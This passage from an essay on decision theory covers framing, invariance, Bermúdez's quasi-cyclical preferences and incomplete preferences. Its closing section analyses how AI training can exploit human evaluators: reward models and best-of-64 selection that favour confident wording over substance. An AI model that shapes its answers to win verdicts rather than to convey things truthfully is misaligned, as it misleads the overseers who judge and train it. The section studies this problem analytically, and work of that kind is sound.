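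Their example is the choice between surgery and radiation for lung cancer. One test is that 90 of 100 surgery patients live through the post-operative period, and another is that 10 of 100 die in it. The survival version of the problem combines all the survival figures into one long test, t1, and the mortality version combines all the mortality figures into another, t2. A person who reads the survival version is in effect comparing two programs:

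if t1 then surgery else a

if t1 then radiation else a

Here a is any fixed action. Both programs lead to a when t1 is false, so the chooser's preference between them can depend only on what she wants when t1 is true. In the mortality version, t2 replaces t1. "90 live" and "10 die" are different strings of symbols, and the grammar of the programs doesn't connect them, so the chooser has to make the connection herself.

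She makes it through what Blume and colleagues call her theory, the set of tests that she takes to be true whatever happens. A sophisticated chooser's theory includes the statement that k out of 100 patients live exactly when 100 − k die. To see what this does, take only the tests L (90 of 100 live) and D (10 of 100 die), which can be true or false in four combinations:

| Combination | if L then surgery else a | if D then surgery else a |
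|---|---|---|
| L true, D true | surgery | surgery |
| L true, D false | surgery | a |
| L false, D true | a | surgery |
| L false, D false | a | a |

Someone whose theory doesn't connect L with D regards all four combinations as possible. The two programs lead to different actions in the middle rows, so she can prefer one program to the other without violating any axioms. Someone who knows that L is true exactly when D is true rules out the middle rows. In both remaining rows the programs lead to the same action, so she has to be indifferent between the two programs.

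This requirement follows from an axiom that Blume and colleagues call cancellation, which is stronger than Tversky and Kahneman's principle of the same name. Suppose we pair the programs on one list with those on another, and the two lists lead to the same actions the same number of times in every combination she considers possible. If she finds the program on the first list at least as good as its partner in every pair but the last, then she must find the program on the second list at least as good as its partner in the last pair. When each list contains just one program, there are no earlier pairs to check, so she must find each program at least as good as the other, which makes her indifferent between them.

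By the same reasoning, a sophisticated chooser won't switch treatments. She is indifferent between surgery under t1 and surgery under t2, and likewise for radiation, so if she prefers surgery in the survival version, she must also prefer it in the mortality version. Radiation was more popular in the mortality version, and Blume and colleagues read this as a sign that some people's theories didn't connect the two sets of figures.

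Macchi and Zulato's results support this reading. For a student who misread the cumulative deaths as separate figures, the mortality version described a different treatment.

However, the model can't explain the result by itself, because it is equally compatible with the opposite result, in which more people choose radiation in the survival version. And if an analyst infers a person's theory from her choices alone, nothing she chooses can violate invariance, because any switch would only show that she hadn't recognised the two descriptions as equivalent. The analyst needs separate evidence of what the person recognises, such as her answer when she sees both descriptions side by side.

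It also matters whether she must already recognise the equivalence or would only have to recognise it on reflection. A patient who would see after a minute's thought that 90 survivors means 10 deaths, but hasn't thought about it, satisfies the axioms of Blume and colleagues, which require only that her preferences fit her current beliefs. She violates Tversky and Kahneman's 1986 principle, which goes by what she would accept on reflection. The 1986 principle is the better guide to whether she has made a mistake, since overlooking the equivalence is a mistake even if her preferences follow consistently from it.

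The basic model still assumes that the chooser never overlooks a purely logical equivalence, such as the one between a test and its double negation. Blume and colleagues represent people who do overlook such equivalences by allowing states in which a statement and its negation are both true, or in which neither is.

### Differences that could justify a preference

A chooser who recognises that two descriptions list the same outcomes might still say that they are different options to her. The philosopher John Broome proposed a rule for such claims: outcomes should count as different only if it would be rational to prefer one to the other. Gustafsson's rule for when two outcomes are the same is very similar.

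Without a limit of this kind, a person could explain away any inconsistency. Suppose she prefers the P-bet to the $-bet, the $-bet to $8, and $8 to the P-bet. She could say that getting the P-bet after turning down the $-bet is a different outcome from getting it after turning down $8. If she treats the $-bet and the $8 in the same way, her three preferences concern six different outcomes and so don't form a cycle.

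She could defend herself against description invariance in the same way. The principle applies to her choices from one menu under two equivalent frames, f and g. But if the frame is part of each option, she chooses among options-described-by-f under f and options-described-by-g under g, so she never faces the same menu under both frames. She can then choose anything under each frame without violating the principle. If nobody can violate the principle, it can't guide anyone's choices, and experimenters can't derive predictions from it to test.

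Broome's rule requires her to give a reason for each distinction. Suppose that losing the P-bet after turning down a certain $8 would leave her feeling foolish, but losing it after turning down another gamble would not. She can reasonably want to avoid that feeling, so she may count these as two outcomes, and her preferences need not form a cycle. But if the outcomes differ only in their labels, preferring one to the other would be irrational, so they count as one and the cycle remains. In the disease problem, "200 people will be saved" and "400 people will die" describe the same people living and the same people dying, if both numbers are exact, so it is hard to see what could justify preferring one to the other.

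Nobody can apply Broome's rule without first deciding which preferences are rational, so invariance is no longer a purely formal test of consistency. Two people who disagree about whether resentment is a good reason to avoid a card surcharge will also disagree about whether a customer who avoids surcharges but forgoes discounts violates invariance. But an analyst who lists the outcomes makes the same kind of judgement. An experimenter who leaves the typeface of the question off her list has already decided that it gives nobody a reason to choose differently. Broome's rule makes that decision explicit, so others can challenge it.

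### Agamemnon's two preferences

The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez argued in 2022 that invariance fails even for people who know that two descriptions are of the same act. One of his examples comes from Aeschylus's play *Agamemnon*. The Greek fleet can't sail to Troy because there is no wind, and a prophet tells its commander, Agamemnon, that he must sacrifice his daughter Iphigenia to the goddess Artemis. If he refuses, he fails his ships and his people. According to Bermúdez, Agamemnon has two preferences:

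- He prefers Following Artemis's Will to Failing his Ships and People.
- He prefers Failing his Ships and People to Murdering his Daughter.

Agamemnon prefers following Artemis's will to failing the fleet, and failing the fleet to murdering his daughter, even though he knows that following Artemis's will and murdering his daughter are the same act. Bermúdez calls such preferences quasi-cyclical. They don't form an ordinary cycle, because the ranking is consistent as long as the two descriptions remain separate. But if we replace both descriptions with "Iphigenia's death", he prefers her death to failing the fleet and failing the fleet to her death.

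Dohrn (2024), in *Can quasi-cyclical preferences be rational?*, sets out Bermúdez's argument in detail. With the step from reasons to preferences written out, it runs:

1. People don't have preferences about bare outcomes. They have preferences about outcomes framed in a certain way.
2. A person can therefore prefer an outcome to an alternative under one frame and prefer the alternative under another, even if she knows that both frames describe the same outcome.
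3. Different frames bring out different reasons, and some reasons lose their force outside their frame.
4. In a complex situation, a rational person should respond to all the important reasons, so she should look at the situation through more than one frame.
5. If she forms quasi-cyclical preferences in this way, they result from a rational process and are rational too.

Bermúdez adds that the frames mustn't contradict each other or depend on false beliefs. He doesn't defend every framing effect. Ivanković (2022), reviewing Bermúdez's book *Frame It Again*, reports that Bermúdez accepts the usual verdict on the standard experiments. If someone learns that the two descriptions of the beef or of the disease programs are equivalent and still doesn't adjust her preferences, she is irrational. On this view, the people in Deborah Frisch's experiments who saw that they had switched and still thought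 the two versions deserved different answers were wrong.

Bermúdez's defence applies to cases where each frame brings out something important. In another of Bermúdez's examples, described by Ivanković, George Orwell is fighting in the Spanish Civil War and at first sees the enemy soldiers as fascists. When one runs past half-dressed, holding up his trousers, Orwell also sees him as a fellow human being. A soldier who saw only a fascist would miss something. For Bermúdez, an Agamemnon who saw only the goddess's command would likewise be less rational than one who felt torn. Ivanković wonders whether this would be a failure of rationality or just of thoughtfulness.

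### Aspects and whole outcomes

Several commentators accept that Agamemnon is torn but deny that he has two conflicting preferences about the same outcome. In *Frames, trade-offs, and perspectives*, Weisel and Zultan (2022) argue that Bermúdez confuses preferences about aspects of outcomes with preferences about the outcomes themselves, and that Agamemnon faces an ordinary trade-off.

Lau, in *Ceteris paribus preferences, rational framing effects, and the extensionality principle*, similarly argues that someone who says she prefers coffee to tea means that she prefers it other things being equal, so she can consistently choose tea over a watery, overpriced coffee. Lau reads both statements about Agamemnon this way. Other things being equal, he would rather fail his fleet than kill his daughter, but other things are not equal here.

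Both statements can be true of a person with a single consistent ranking. Suppose, using invented numbers, that Agamemnon assigns −10 to killing his daughter, −8 to failing his fleet, −5 to defying Artemis and 0 to obeying her. Taken separately, obeying Artemis is better than failing the fleet, and failing the fleet is better than killing his daughter. But he can't choose these things separately. If he refuses the sacrifice, he fails the fleet and defies the goddess, for a total of −13. If he carries it out, he kills his daughter and obeys the goddess, for a total of −10. He therefore prefers the sacrifice, however it is described.

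Ivanković asks whether Bermúdez's examples involve only "quasi-preferences", meaning considerations that a person hasn't yet turned into a decision. He notes that most of the people in the examples are struggling to decide, and that Bermúdez never describes their quasi-cyclical preferences as strict.

This is the simplest reading of the examples, and it explains why Agamemnon finds the choice painful without assuming that he ranks one act in two ways. To rule it out, Bermúdez needs a reason to think the considerations can't be combined the way they are in the numbers above.

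### Whether the reasons must lead to one preference

According to Dohrn, the usual view in decision theory is that desires, emotions and reasons can depend on frames but preferences cannot, because a preference is what a person has after taking everything into account. Francesco Guala defended this view in his commentary on Bermúdez. Macbeth, Bermúdez's other main example, wants to be king and also wants to do his duty to King Duncan, his kinsman and guest. On Guala's view, these are conflicting desires, and Macbeth has to resolve the conflict to form a preference.

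Bermúdez replied to his commentators in *Frames and rationality* (2022). In passages that Dohrn quotes, he argues that people can't always turn frame-relative reasons into a frame-neutral preference, because stepping back from a frame can make its reasons less compelling. When some reasons can't be considered together, he thinks a rational person may have more than one ranking, each of which takes as much into account as possible.

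Dohrn points out that this argument doesn't show that preferences depend on frames. If a reason affects someone only within a frame, it may have no influence on the preference she forms when she steps back from it. It is also unclear whether Bermúdez means that people happen to overlook these reasons or that they would be wrong to leave them out.

The examples suggest that people can consider such reasons together. In Aeschylus's play, Agamemnon mentions both his daughter's blood and his duty to the fleet in a single speech, and asks which is worse. Bermúdez also recommends that people who disagree about an issue such as gun regulation frame it in several ways at once, though he suggests they might really be switching quickly between frames. But someone who switches quickly can still remember the reasons she saw a moment ago and give them some weight, even if they now feel less pressing.

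Fisher (2022) raises a related objection in *Defining preferences over framed outcomes does not secure agents' rationality*. The people in Bermúdez's examples know that both frames describe the same outcome, so they must be able to think about that outcome neutrally. According to Dohrn's summary, Fisher concludes that they are rationally committed to forming a preference that takes everything into account.

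The first part of this objection is strong. Agamemnon can't know that following Artemis's will and murdering his daughter are the same act unless he can think about the act in a way that doesn't depend on either description. This undermines Bermúdez's claim that people can only have preferences about framed outcomes. The second part needs more support, because Agamemnon might see that both descriptions refer to Iphigenia's death and still be unable to say whether it is better or worse than failing the fleet.

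### What Agamemnon should do

Bermúdez rejects ordinary cycles because whatever the person chooses, there is something else she prefers. Dohrn's main argument is that the same is true of Agamemnon. If he sacrifices Iphigenia, he has murdered his daughter, and he prefers failing the fleet to that. If he refuses, he has failed the fleet, and he prefers following Artemis's will to that. He knows all this when he chooses, so keeping the descriptions separate doesn't help him.

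Dohrn therefore distinguishes two ways preferences can be rational. They are input-rational if they result from a good process of deliberation, and output-rational if they can guide a rational choice. He illustrates the difference with Jean Valjean in Victor Hugo's *Les Misérables*. Another man faces unjust punishment for Valjean's old offences. Valjean can save him by giving himself up, or he can stay in disguise and go on supporting a community that depends on him. He spends a night looking at the choice in different ways. Dohrn accepts that this is a rational way to deliberate, and grants for the sake of argument that quasi-cyclical preferences could be input-rational. But if Valjean still has both preferences in the morning, they can't guide his choice.

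Perhaps Agamemnon could act on whichever frame is most salient, which is how the philosopher Richard Pettigrew interprets Bermúdez. Pettigrew thinks that a person who does this has really settled on one consistent set of preferences. Dohrn adds that the choice would then depend on which frame happened to be salient. Other people could also influence it. If Agamemnon acts on the last description he hears, a priest who wants the sacrifice only has to mention Artemis last. If there is a way to work out which frame ought to be salient, Agamemnon can use it to decide, and he no longer needs the other preference.

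Bermúdez suggested to Dohrn that people with quasi-cyclical preferences may not be acting in a fully conscious, deliberate and voluntary way. As Dohrn replies, this would make it harder to claim that they are rational.

Bermúdez also treats regret as a sign that the second preference survives the decision. Macbeth kills Duncan and feels remorse, which would make sense if he had preferred doing his duty all along. But he would feel the same remorse if his preference had changed after the murder, or if he had always strongly wanted not to kill Duncan but his ambition was stronger. His remorse therefore isn't independent evidence of quasi-cyclical preferences.

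The disagreement is partly about the word "preference". Bermúdez treats a preference as a psychological state that need not show up in action. Dohrn agrees that people can have preferences they never act on, but he thinks a preference must be capable of guiding a choice. If "preference" covers anything that attracts a person to an option under some description, Agamemnon clearly has quasi-cyclical preferences. But description invariance, as Salant and Rubinstein state it, is about what people choose, so feeling drawn both ways doesn't violate it. Agamemnon would violate it only if he would carry out the sacrifice under one description and refuse it under the other, and Bermúdez gives little reason to think this would be rational.

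### Reframing as a way to change one's mind

Bermúdez has a better case that reframing helps people choose well. One of his examples is self-control. Someone is about to take a small reward now instead of a larger one later, but she decides to wait once she thinks of waiting as "having successfully resisted temptation". Bermúdez says she prefers the small reward to the larger one and prefers having resisted temptation to the small reward, even though she knows that resisting temptation and waiting for the larger reward are the same thing.

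Lau replies that if resisting temptation has value, that value was part of the later reward from the start, and the tempted person undervalued the reward by leaving it out. He also doubts that thinking about virtue usually does much to help people resist temptation. Dohrn argues that successful reframing replaces the person's first preference with a new one. If she kept both, she would still prefer the small reward under one description, and reframing wouldn't have solved her problem.

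The same replies apply to an example about two people whose car is stuck in a snowdrift. Each can dig or stay inside, with these payoffs (yours first):

| | The other person stays | The other person digs |
|---|---|---|
| You stay | 0, 0 | 4, 1 |
| You dig | 1, 4 | 2, 2 |

If you think only of yourself, you most prefer to stay inside while the other person digs, but if you think of the two of you as a team and care about fairness, you most prefer that both dig. Bermúdez argues that concern for fairness can rationally lead you from the first ranking to the second, which leaves you with quasi-cyclical preferences. But if fairness is a good enough reason to dig, it is also a good enough reason to give up the selfish ranking. If you keep both rankings, your preferences don't favour digging over staying inside.

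Dohrn finds Bermúdez's argument stronger for political disagreements. An opponent of gun regulation may see it as interference with freedom, and a supporter may see it as protection from violence. The supporter might have to partly adopt her opponent's frame to fully understand his reasons, and that could change her preferences. But if she comes to prefer both freedom to interference and safety to violence, with no way to decide between them, her own preferences now contain the same conflict. She could also understand her opponent's view of freedom by comparing it with other views, without adopting it.

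Lau describes another way framing can be rational, in which a person chooses the frame. A student might do well on a difficult course only if she thinks of intelligence as something she can develop. It could then be rational for her to take the course with that attitude but not without it. This doesn't violate invariance, because taking the course with the attitude and taking it without are different options with different likely results. They also count as different under Broome's rule, since she has a good reason to prefer one to the other.

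Agamemnon could make a similar choice. If he is going to carry out the sacrifice, he might prefer to think of it as obedience because that would be easier to live with. This preference is between two states of his own mind, and Iphigenia dies in both, so it gives him no reason to think her death is better than failing the fleet.

People who can choose their frames may choose the ones that suit them. *Distinguishing self-involving from self-serving choices in framing effects*, a 2022 commentary on Bermúdez, warns that such self-serving reasoning can be rational from the person's own point of view and irrational from anyone else's. Macbeth, for example, finds it easier to kill Duncan when he frames the murder as bravely taking the throne. Bermúdez's requirement that frames be consistent and free of false beliefs doesn't exclude this frame, because the murder would take courage and would win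 Macbeth the throne. To see what is wrong with the frame, Macbeth has to weigh the throne against everything else he knows about the murder, including that Duncan is his guest.

A person may do all this weighing and still find neither option better. That would be a reason to say that she has no settled preference between them, rather than two opposite preferences.

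## Incomplete preferences and conflicting answers

Most arguments about invariance assume that a person already ranks the options and that she reports this ranking, accurately or inaccurately, when she answers. If so, when two of her answers conflict, she has misreported her ranking at least once. But if she has no settled ranking, she has not misreported anything, and it is less clear what rule she has broken.

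### Constructing a preference while answering

Slovic contrasts three views of what people do when they state a preference. The first is that their values exist in the way body temperature does, and they report them as well as they can, perhaps with some bias. The second is that they know their values directly, as they know the multiplication table. The third, which he finds best supported, is that people often construct a preference while answering. He illustrates this view with a baseball umpire who says of pitches, "They ain't nothing till I call them", a joke he borrows from Tversky and Thaler.

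On this view, a person works out her answer when asked, rather than looking it up on a "master list" of preferences. She may start from one number and adjust it, pick the option that is better on the most important feature, ignore whatever the options have in common, or think of extra considerations that favour one of them. Different questions encourage different methods, so her ranking of the same options can depend on the question.

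In one of Slovic's examples, people chose between two highway safety programs, and 67% chose the one that saved more lives at a higher cost per life. Other people saw the same problem with one figure missing and filled in the value that would make the programs equally attractive. Only 4% of their answers implied a preference for the program that saved more lives. If people had reported an existing ranking with small errors, the two methods should not have differed by 63 percentage points.

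In 1989, Schkade and Johnson used a computer to record what people looked at while they chose between bets and priced them. People whose choices and prices conflicted had spent a larger share of their time looking at the payoffs when pricing than when choosing. The difference was small among people whose answers were consistent.

None of this proves that they had no ranking to report. Two badly calibrated thermometers can give very different readings for a patient with a definite temperature. But patients with a high reading on one thermometer should tend to have a high reading on the other. In the Warwick experiment, the values people stated for the $-bet were almost unrelated to the values implied by their choices, which is hard to explain if both reflected a single underlying value.

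Slovic limits his claim to options that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as jobs, homes, surgical treatments and gambles. Someone who has drunk tea every morning for thirty years probably doesn't construct her preference for it when a waiter asks.

If investigators help create the preferences they measure, they can't treat their questions as neutral. In 1993, Slovic and two colleagues argued that people who design surveys on the value of the environment should work as architects, helping respondents build a value they can defend, not as archaeologists uncovering one. The philosopher Douglas MacLean saw a harder problem for doctors who leave the choice of treatment to the patient. A doctor's explanation may help form the preference he is supposed to respect, so he has to help the patient form it without dominating her.

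### No ranking and exact ties

A person's preferences are complete if, for any two options, she prefers one to the other or is indifferent between them. They are incomplete if, for some pair, she neither prefers one option nor is indifferent. Incompleteness is easy to confuse with indifference because in both cases she prefers neither option. Slightly improving one option can distinguish the two cases.

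Suppose a person can have either a hat or $14. If she is indifferent, the hat is worth exactly $14 to her, so she must prefer $15 to the hat. But suppose instead, as in an example from McKenzie and colleagues, that she values the hat at somewhere between $10 and $20 and has no more precise value in mind. Then her preferences don't rank the hat against either $14 or $15, even though she prefers $15 to $14.

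McKenzie and colleagues describe two ways such gaps can arise. One is imprecision. Suppose a person scores options on two features, and a point on the first feature is worth between two and three points on the second. The table shows the total value of three options at each end of that range, with their scores in brackets.

| Points of the second feature that one point of the first is worth | Option (5, 5) | Option (4, 6) | Option (4, 7.5) |
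|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 15 | 14 | 15.5 |
| Three | 20 | 18 | 19.5 |

The first option beats the second at either weight, so her values rank it above the second. They don't rank the first against the third, because which of those is better depends on a weight she hasn't fixed.

The other source is conflict. A person may accept two ways of evaluating her options but have no principle for deciding between them when they conflict. Jean-Paul Sartre wrote of a student who felt a duty to leave France to fight the Nazis and a duty to stay with his mother. The philosopher Isaac Levi discussed decision making under unresolved conflict in his 1986 book *Hard Choices*.

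Both cases differ from failing to work out which option is best. A borrower who wants only to pay as little as possible has a best mortgage, even if she can't do the sums. If a change of wording leads her to pick a different mortgage, at least one of her choices is probably costing her money. Her values determine which mortgage is best, so she can't excuse the inconsistency by saying they are incomplete.

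### Whether different answers break a rule

McKenzie and colleagues argue that description invariance depends on completeness. Their reconstruction of the case for it runs roughly as follows:

1. If a person's preferences are complete and transitive, one of the options on offer will nearly always be best, because exact ties are rare.
2. If frames tell her nothing relevant to the decision, the same option is best under every frame.
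3. Therefore, if she chooses differently under two frames, at least one of her choices is worse than another option she could have had.

If a person's preferences are incomplete, choices that vary with the frame need not go against them. Suppose she has no ranking between two options, and nothing else on offer is better than either. If she takes one under one frame and the other under another, she has not passed up anything she preferred in either case. The same reasoning applies to procedure invariance if we replace the two frames with two ways of asking.

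The argument works only if a rational person may have incomplete preferences. McKenzie and colleagues point out that completeness would require an exact sum for the hat, down to a fraction of a cent, above which she prefers the money and below which she prefers the hat. They know of no evidence that people have such exact sums and no clear argument that they should. In their view, a theory of rational choice can't prescribe how precisely people should value things, just as it doesn't prescribe what they should value.

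If a person has to pick either the hat or the $14, picking one doesn't mean that she prefers it. So even if everyone has to choose in the end, as a defender of completeness could reply, it doesn't follow that everyone's preferences are complete.

Exact ties also permit switching, and experimenters often create them by giving the options the same average outcome. Each program in the disease problem saves 200 people on average, so someone who cares only about the average can change programs when the description changes without making a worse choice.

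Two recent experiments suggest that some people's preferences are in fact incomplete. In the experiment reported in *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences* (2021), participants could select several options from a menu instead of one, and some could also decline to choose. Models in which people maximize stable preferences, possibly with ties or gaps, fitted nearly 60% of participants well. That figure combines three models, so it isn't the share of people with incomplete preferences.

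Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill (2025), in *Difficult Decisions*, tested more directly for gaps in people's preferences. They worked out which choices under uncertainty are compatible with broad classes of complete preferences, and treated choices outside that set as signs that people couldn't rank the options. Even flexible models with complete preferences often couldn't account for the choices of people who violated expected utility theory. Neither experiment shows that the people who switch in the disease problem, or whose preferences reverse between choosing and pricing, are the ones who can't rank the options.

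### Why the answers lean one way

If people with no ranking picked at random, the two kinds of preference reversal should be about equally common, but in practice one is far more common than the other. However, people can make permissible choices without choosing at random. A diner who can't rank two dishes may always order whichever comes first on the menu. An experimenter could predict her choices, but she never gets a dish she ranks below the other.

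Incompleteness and scale compatibility can therefore both hold, because they explain different things. Scale compatibility can explain why the $-bet does better in pricing, and incompleteness, where it exists, can explain why this need not be an error. The illustration of the contingent weighting model showed how the two fit together. With a weight of 0.8 on the prize, the P-bet was worth more than the $-bet ($7.30 against $4.48), but with a weight of 1.1 it was worth less ($7.96 against $10.45).

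Suppose a person's values allow any weight between 0.8 and 1.1, so she has no ranking of the two bets. She may choose the P-bet, which is better at the lower weight, and price the $-bet at $10 and the P-bet at $7.90, which is close to what they are worth at the higher weight. Each answer fits a weight she accepts. But no weight in the range would justify pricing the $-bet at $12.

Someone who defends a reversal this way needs to establish the range independently of the conflicting answers. Otherwise, any reversal would count as permissible, because a wide enough range can include any two answers.

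In the Warwick results, people on average valued the $-bet directly at nearly three times what their choices implied. For both figures to be permissible, the typical participant's values would have to leave the worth of a simple bet open across that whole range. Participants also didn't choose as if they were torn, since most of those who reversed had chosen the P-bet all eight times.

The students in the 1971 experiment didn't report being torn either. Those who reversed had rated their preference for the P-bet at least as strong as the other students had rated theirs. A defender of the incompleteness explanation can answer that people may repeat a choice out of habit, and that a person may feel strongly because choosing brings only some of her values to mind. Still, these results look more like evidence of two definite preferences, one for each task, than of an incomplete preference.

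### Trades that leave a person worse off

Even if each answer is permissible, a series of them can do harm. Suppose the person with the imprecise value for the hat starts with $15. A trader offers her the hat for the $15, and she accepts, since she has no ranking between the two. He then offers her $14 for the hat, and she accepts that too. She ends up with $14, though she prefers $15.

This differs from the money pump described earlier because her preferences contain no cycle. She never preferred the hat to $15, or $14 to the hat. The trader only needs her to accept offers she could also have refused, and he may be able to persuade her by describing each offer attractively.

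McKenzie and colleagues accept that choices that are harmless separately can be bad together. They cite the paired decisions in which most people took the sure gain and the risky loss, a combination $10 worse than the opposite pair. People prefer more money to less, so an imprecise attitude to risk can't justify choosing the worse combination.

*Choices without preferences* (2025) offers a way to avoid such losses without completing one's preferences. It divides the theory of rational choice into a theory of preference and a theory of implementation, which covers how to act when preferences don't settle a choice. It recommends policies that are either conservative or coherently arbitrary. A conservative person might trade only for things she prefers to what she has, and would then keep her $15. A coherently arbitrary person makes a first choice arbitrarily and then sticks to what it implies.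 If she had given up $15 for the hat, she would refuse to sell it for $14.

These policies protect her, but they also make preference reversals harder to defend. A coherently arbitrary person who has just chosen the P-bet would then give it the higher price. Students in the first 1971 experiment usually did the opposite. They lost nothing, since nobody traded with them. But in the arbitrage experiment by Berg and her co-authors, warning people that they might have to trade on their answers did not by itself make reversals less common.

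McKenzie and colleagues suggest that people try to stay coherent in more familiar situations, and so avoid harmful inconsistencies while allowing harmless ones. If they are right, incompleteness is a good defence for someone who answers two unrelated questions months apart, but a weaker one for someone whose answers together commit her to a losing trade. When separate groups read the two descriptions, as in the original disease experiment, no participant has given conflicting answers.

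### When the first question settles the rest

If a person sticks to her first arbitrary answer, her later answers depend on which question came first, which is called path dependence. Suppose, for example, that two people both value the hat at somewhere between $10 and $20.

- An experimenter first asks one of them to choose between the hat and $12, and she takes the $12. To stay consistent, she must now take any larger sum over the hat.
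- He first asks the other to choose between the hat and $18, and she takes the hat. To stay consistent, she must now take the hat over any smaller sum.

If he then offers each of them $15, the first takes the money and the second takes the hat. Both keep to their answers however often he asks. Someone who saw only the later answers could easily conclude that each had a firm value for the hat from the start, and that their tastes differed.

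Frames and elicitation procedures can both have this effect. A description can tip a person's first choice between two options she can't rank, and she may then stick to that choice under every other description. Similarly, someone who first chooses between two bets might take the P-bet and later price it higher to match, while someone who prices them first might price the $-bet higher and later choose it to match. Their rankings differ because they did the tasks in a different order.

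This kind of path dependence can explain why people with the same values end up with different rankings, but not why one person reverses her own, because if she carried her first answer forward, her second would agree with it. To explain the usual reversal, we have to add that she prices the bets without regard to her earlier choice. That assumption is plausible for the 1971 experiment, where the students did other work in between and then saw the bets one at a time. It doesn't explain why two students in the third experiment refused to change any answers after the experimenter pointed out the conflict.

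### Keeping the rankings that no frame overturns

Economists usually judge whether a policy makes a person better off by what she would choose. If her choices depend on the frame, economists need a rule for what to conclude from them. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, propose keeping only the rankings that her choices never contradict. In their framework, x is unambiguously chosen over y, written x P* y, if she never chooses y when x is available.

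Bernheim and Rangel treat a person's choices as a guide to welfare in their own right, whether or not those choices reveal the person's true objectives. They object that economists who look for a "true utility" behind conflicting choices have to make paternalistic judgements or find some other measure of well-being.

Suppose a person chooses among three options, a, b and c, under two frames, f and g. Her choices are:

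| Menu | Choice under f | Choice under g |
|---|---|---|
| a and b | a | b |
| a and c | a | a |
| b and c | b | b |
| a, b and c | a | b |

She never chooses c when a or b is available, so a P* c and b P* c. But she sometimes chooses a over b and sometimes b over a, so the rule leaves those two unranked. A planner choosing for her should avoid c, but has no guidance on whether to pick a or b.

P* need not be transitive. Suppose that under both frames, f and g, she chooses a from {a, b}, b from {b, c} and a from {a, b, c}, but that she chooses a from {a, c} under f and c from {a, c} under g. Then a P* b and b P* c, but not a P* c, because under g she chooses c when a is available.

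However, P* can never form a cycle. If a P* b, b P* c and c P* a, she could choose nothing from the menu of all three, because she never chooses b when a is available, c when b is available, or a when c is available. Bernheim and Rangel assume that she chooses something from every menu, which rules out such a cycle. The planner can therefore always find at least one option that no other option on the menu beats.

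Bernheim and Rangel use the term "ancillary condition" for any feature of the choice situation that may affect a person's choice but that a planner should not count as part of the options, such as the wording, the default, or the time at which she chooses. To identify these conditions, they suggest asking whether a feature would stay the same if someone else chose for her. A red car is still red if a planner picks it for her, so its colour is part of the option. The time at which she makes her own choice does not carry over to the planner's choice, so it is an ancillary condition.

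Because the rule never overrules a choice, it can't correct obvious mistakes. In the marble lotteries, a person might choose the better lottery when the colours are separate and the worse one when they are merged. If we treat the two displays as frames, the rule leaves the lotteries unranked, although one of them is at least as good whichever marble is drawn. With enough frames, the rule may rank hardly any options.

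Bernheim and Rangel allow an analyst to discard some choices before applying the rule, for instance those made in situations that confuse or manipulate the person. Discarding the choice between the merged lotteries would restore the right answer. Other cases are harder. Suppose someone plans a day ahead to take one option and then takes another when the time comes. Some people would trust the plan because she made it away from temptation, while others would trust the later choice because only then could she properly appreciate the reward. As Bernheim and Rangel say, her choices alone can't resolve the disagreement.

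Salant and Rubinstein pool a person's choices across frames, listing everything she ever chooses from each menu. They identify the conditions under which a single transitive ranking explains the whole list, so that she chooses an option under some frame exactly when nothing else on the menu ranks above it. The choices in the table meet these conditions, with a and b both above c and neither above the other. No such ranking explains the non-transitive example. It would have to put a above b and b above c, and therefore a above c, but she chooses both a and c from the menu {a, c}, depending on the frame.

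Even when a single ranking fits, the pooled list leaves out which frame led to which choice. In the table, whoever sets the frame can decide whether she ends up with a or b. An observer with only the pooled list would know that both are possible, but not how to bring either about. Salant and Rubinstein therefore argue that economists often need to model the effect of the frame.

*Decisions with Endogenous Frames* objects to both approaches on different grounds. It argues that frames matter for a person's welfare even if she can't control them when she chooses. If so, a planner can't ignore the frame when judging how well off she is.

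### Learning from people who answer consistently

Another way to deal with conflicting answers is to look at people whose answers agree. In the disease experiment by McKenzie and colleagues, participants answered both versions. The sure option got 71% in the lives-saved version and 55% in the lives-lost version, and about 20% of participants switched. These three figures determine how the answers must have combined:

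| | Sure option when lives are lost | Gamble when lives are lost |
|---|---|---|
| Sure option when lives are saved | 53% | 18% |
| Gamble when lives are saved | 2% | 27% |

Of the 80% who were consistent, about two-thirds (53 out of 80) chose the sure option both times. If the others have hidden preferences in the same proportions, about two-thirds of all participants prefer the sure option. If we assume nothing about how the others would divide, the share is between 53% and 73%. Even the lower figure is a majority, but only a narrow one, and the figures are rounded.

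When each person sees only one version, nobody can observe who is consistent. An analyst can still estimate the share of consistent people by assuming that a change in wording shifts choices in only one direction. In Tversky and Kahneman's original experiment, this means that everyone who takes the sure option when the description is about deaths would also take it when the description is about survivors. On that assumption, 22% of participants would always choose the sure option, 28% would always gamble, and the other half would switch, so 44% of consistent people prefer the sure option. The assumption can fail, however. Of the 104 people who answered the two-stage game and its equivalent differently, 21 switched in the less common direction.

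Switchers may also differ from everyone else, because people with a definite ranking are more likely to stick to it under both descriptions. Those who switch may do so because they have no ranking. In that case, counting two-thirds of them as secretly preferring the sure option would attribute to them a preference they don't have.

An analyst who wants to correct for the frame can't ask these people to choose without one, because she has to describe the programs somehow. Giving both the number saved and the number who die is a third description, and a person with no settled ranking may construct a new preference in response to it.

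## Whether an invariance failure shows that a verdict was exploited

Developers of AI systems often ask people to judge work that has no answer key, such as a summary, a piece of advice or a research plan. The person judging is the evaluator, and the judgement she expresses is her verdict. Developers use verdicts to check finished systems and to train new ones. For training, they often fit a reward model, a program that predicts which answers evaluators will prefer, and then train the system to give answers that the model scores highly.

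Suppose an evaluator's verdict on an answer changes when someone rewords the answer, and nobody can look up which verdict was right. The inconsistency may be the only visible sign of a problem, but it alone doesn't establish that whoever worded the answer took advantage of the evaluator.

### Movable, exploited and mistaken verdicts

A presenter exploits a verdict by selecting a presentation for its effect on the evaluator rather than for what it truthfully conveys, and thereby obtaining the verdict. The presenter can be a person, an AI system or a training process, and the exploitation need not be intentional. Suppose a developer has a system write 64 answers to each question and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. If evaluators have tended to approve of confident wording, the reward model will score it highly, and the procedure will tend to select it. Even if only one answer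 in ten has such wording, the chance that at least one of 64 independent answers has it is about 99.9% (1 − 0.9^64).

An accusation of exploitation often runs together three claims that need different evidence:

1. The evaluator would have given a different verdict under another presentation.
2. The presenter selected the presentation for its effect on her, and it changed her verdict.
3. The presentation moved her away from what she has reason to judge, such as whether the advice is sound.

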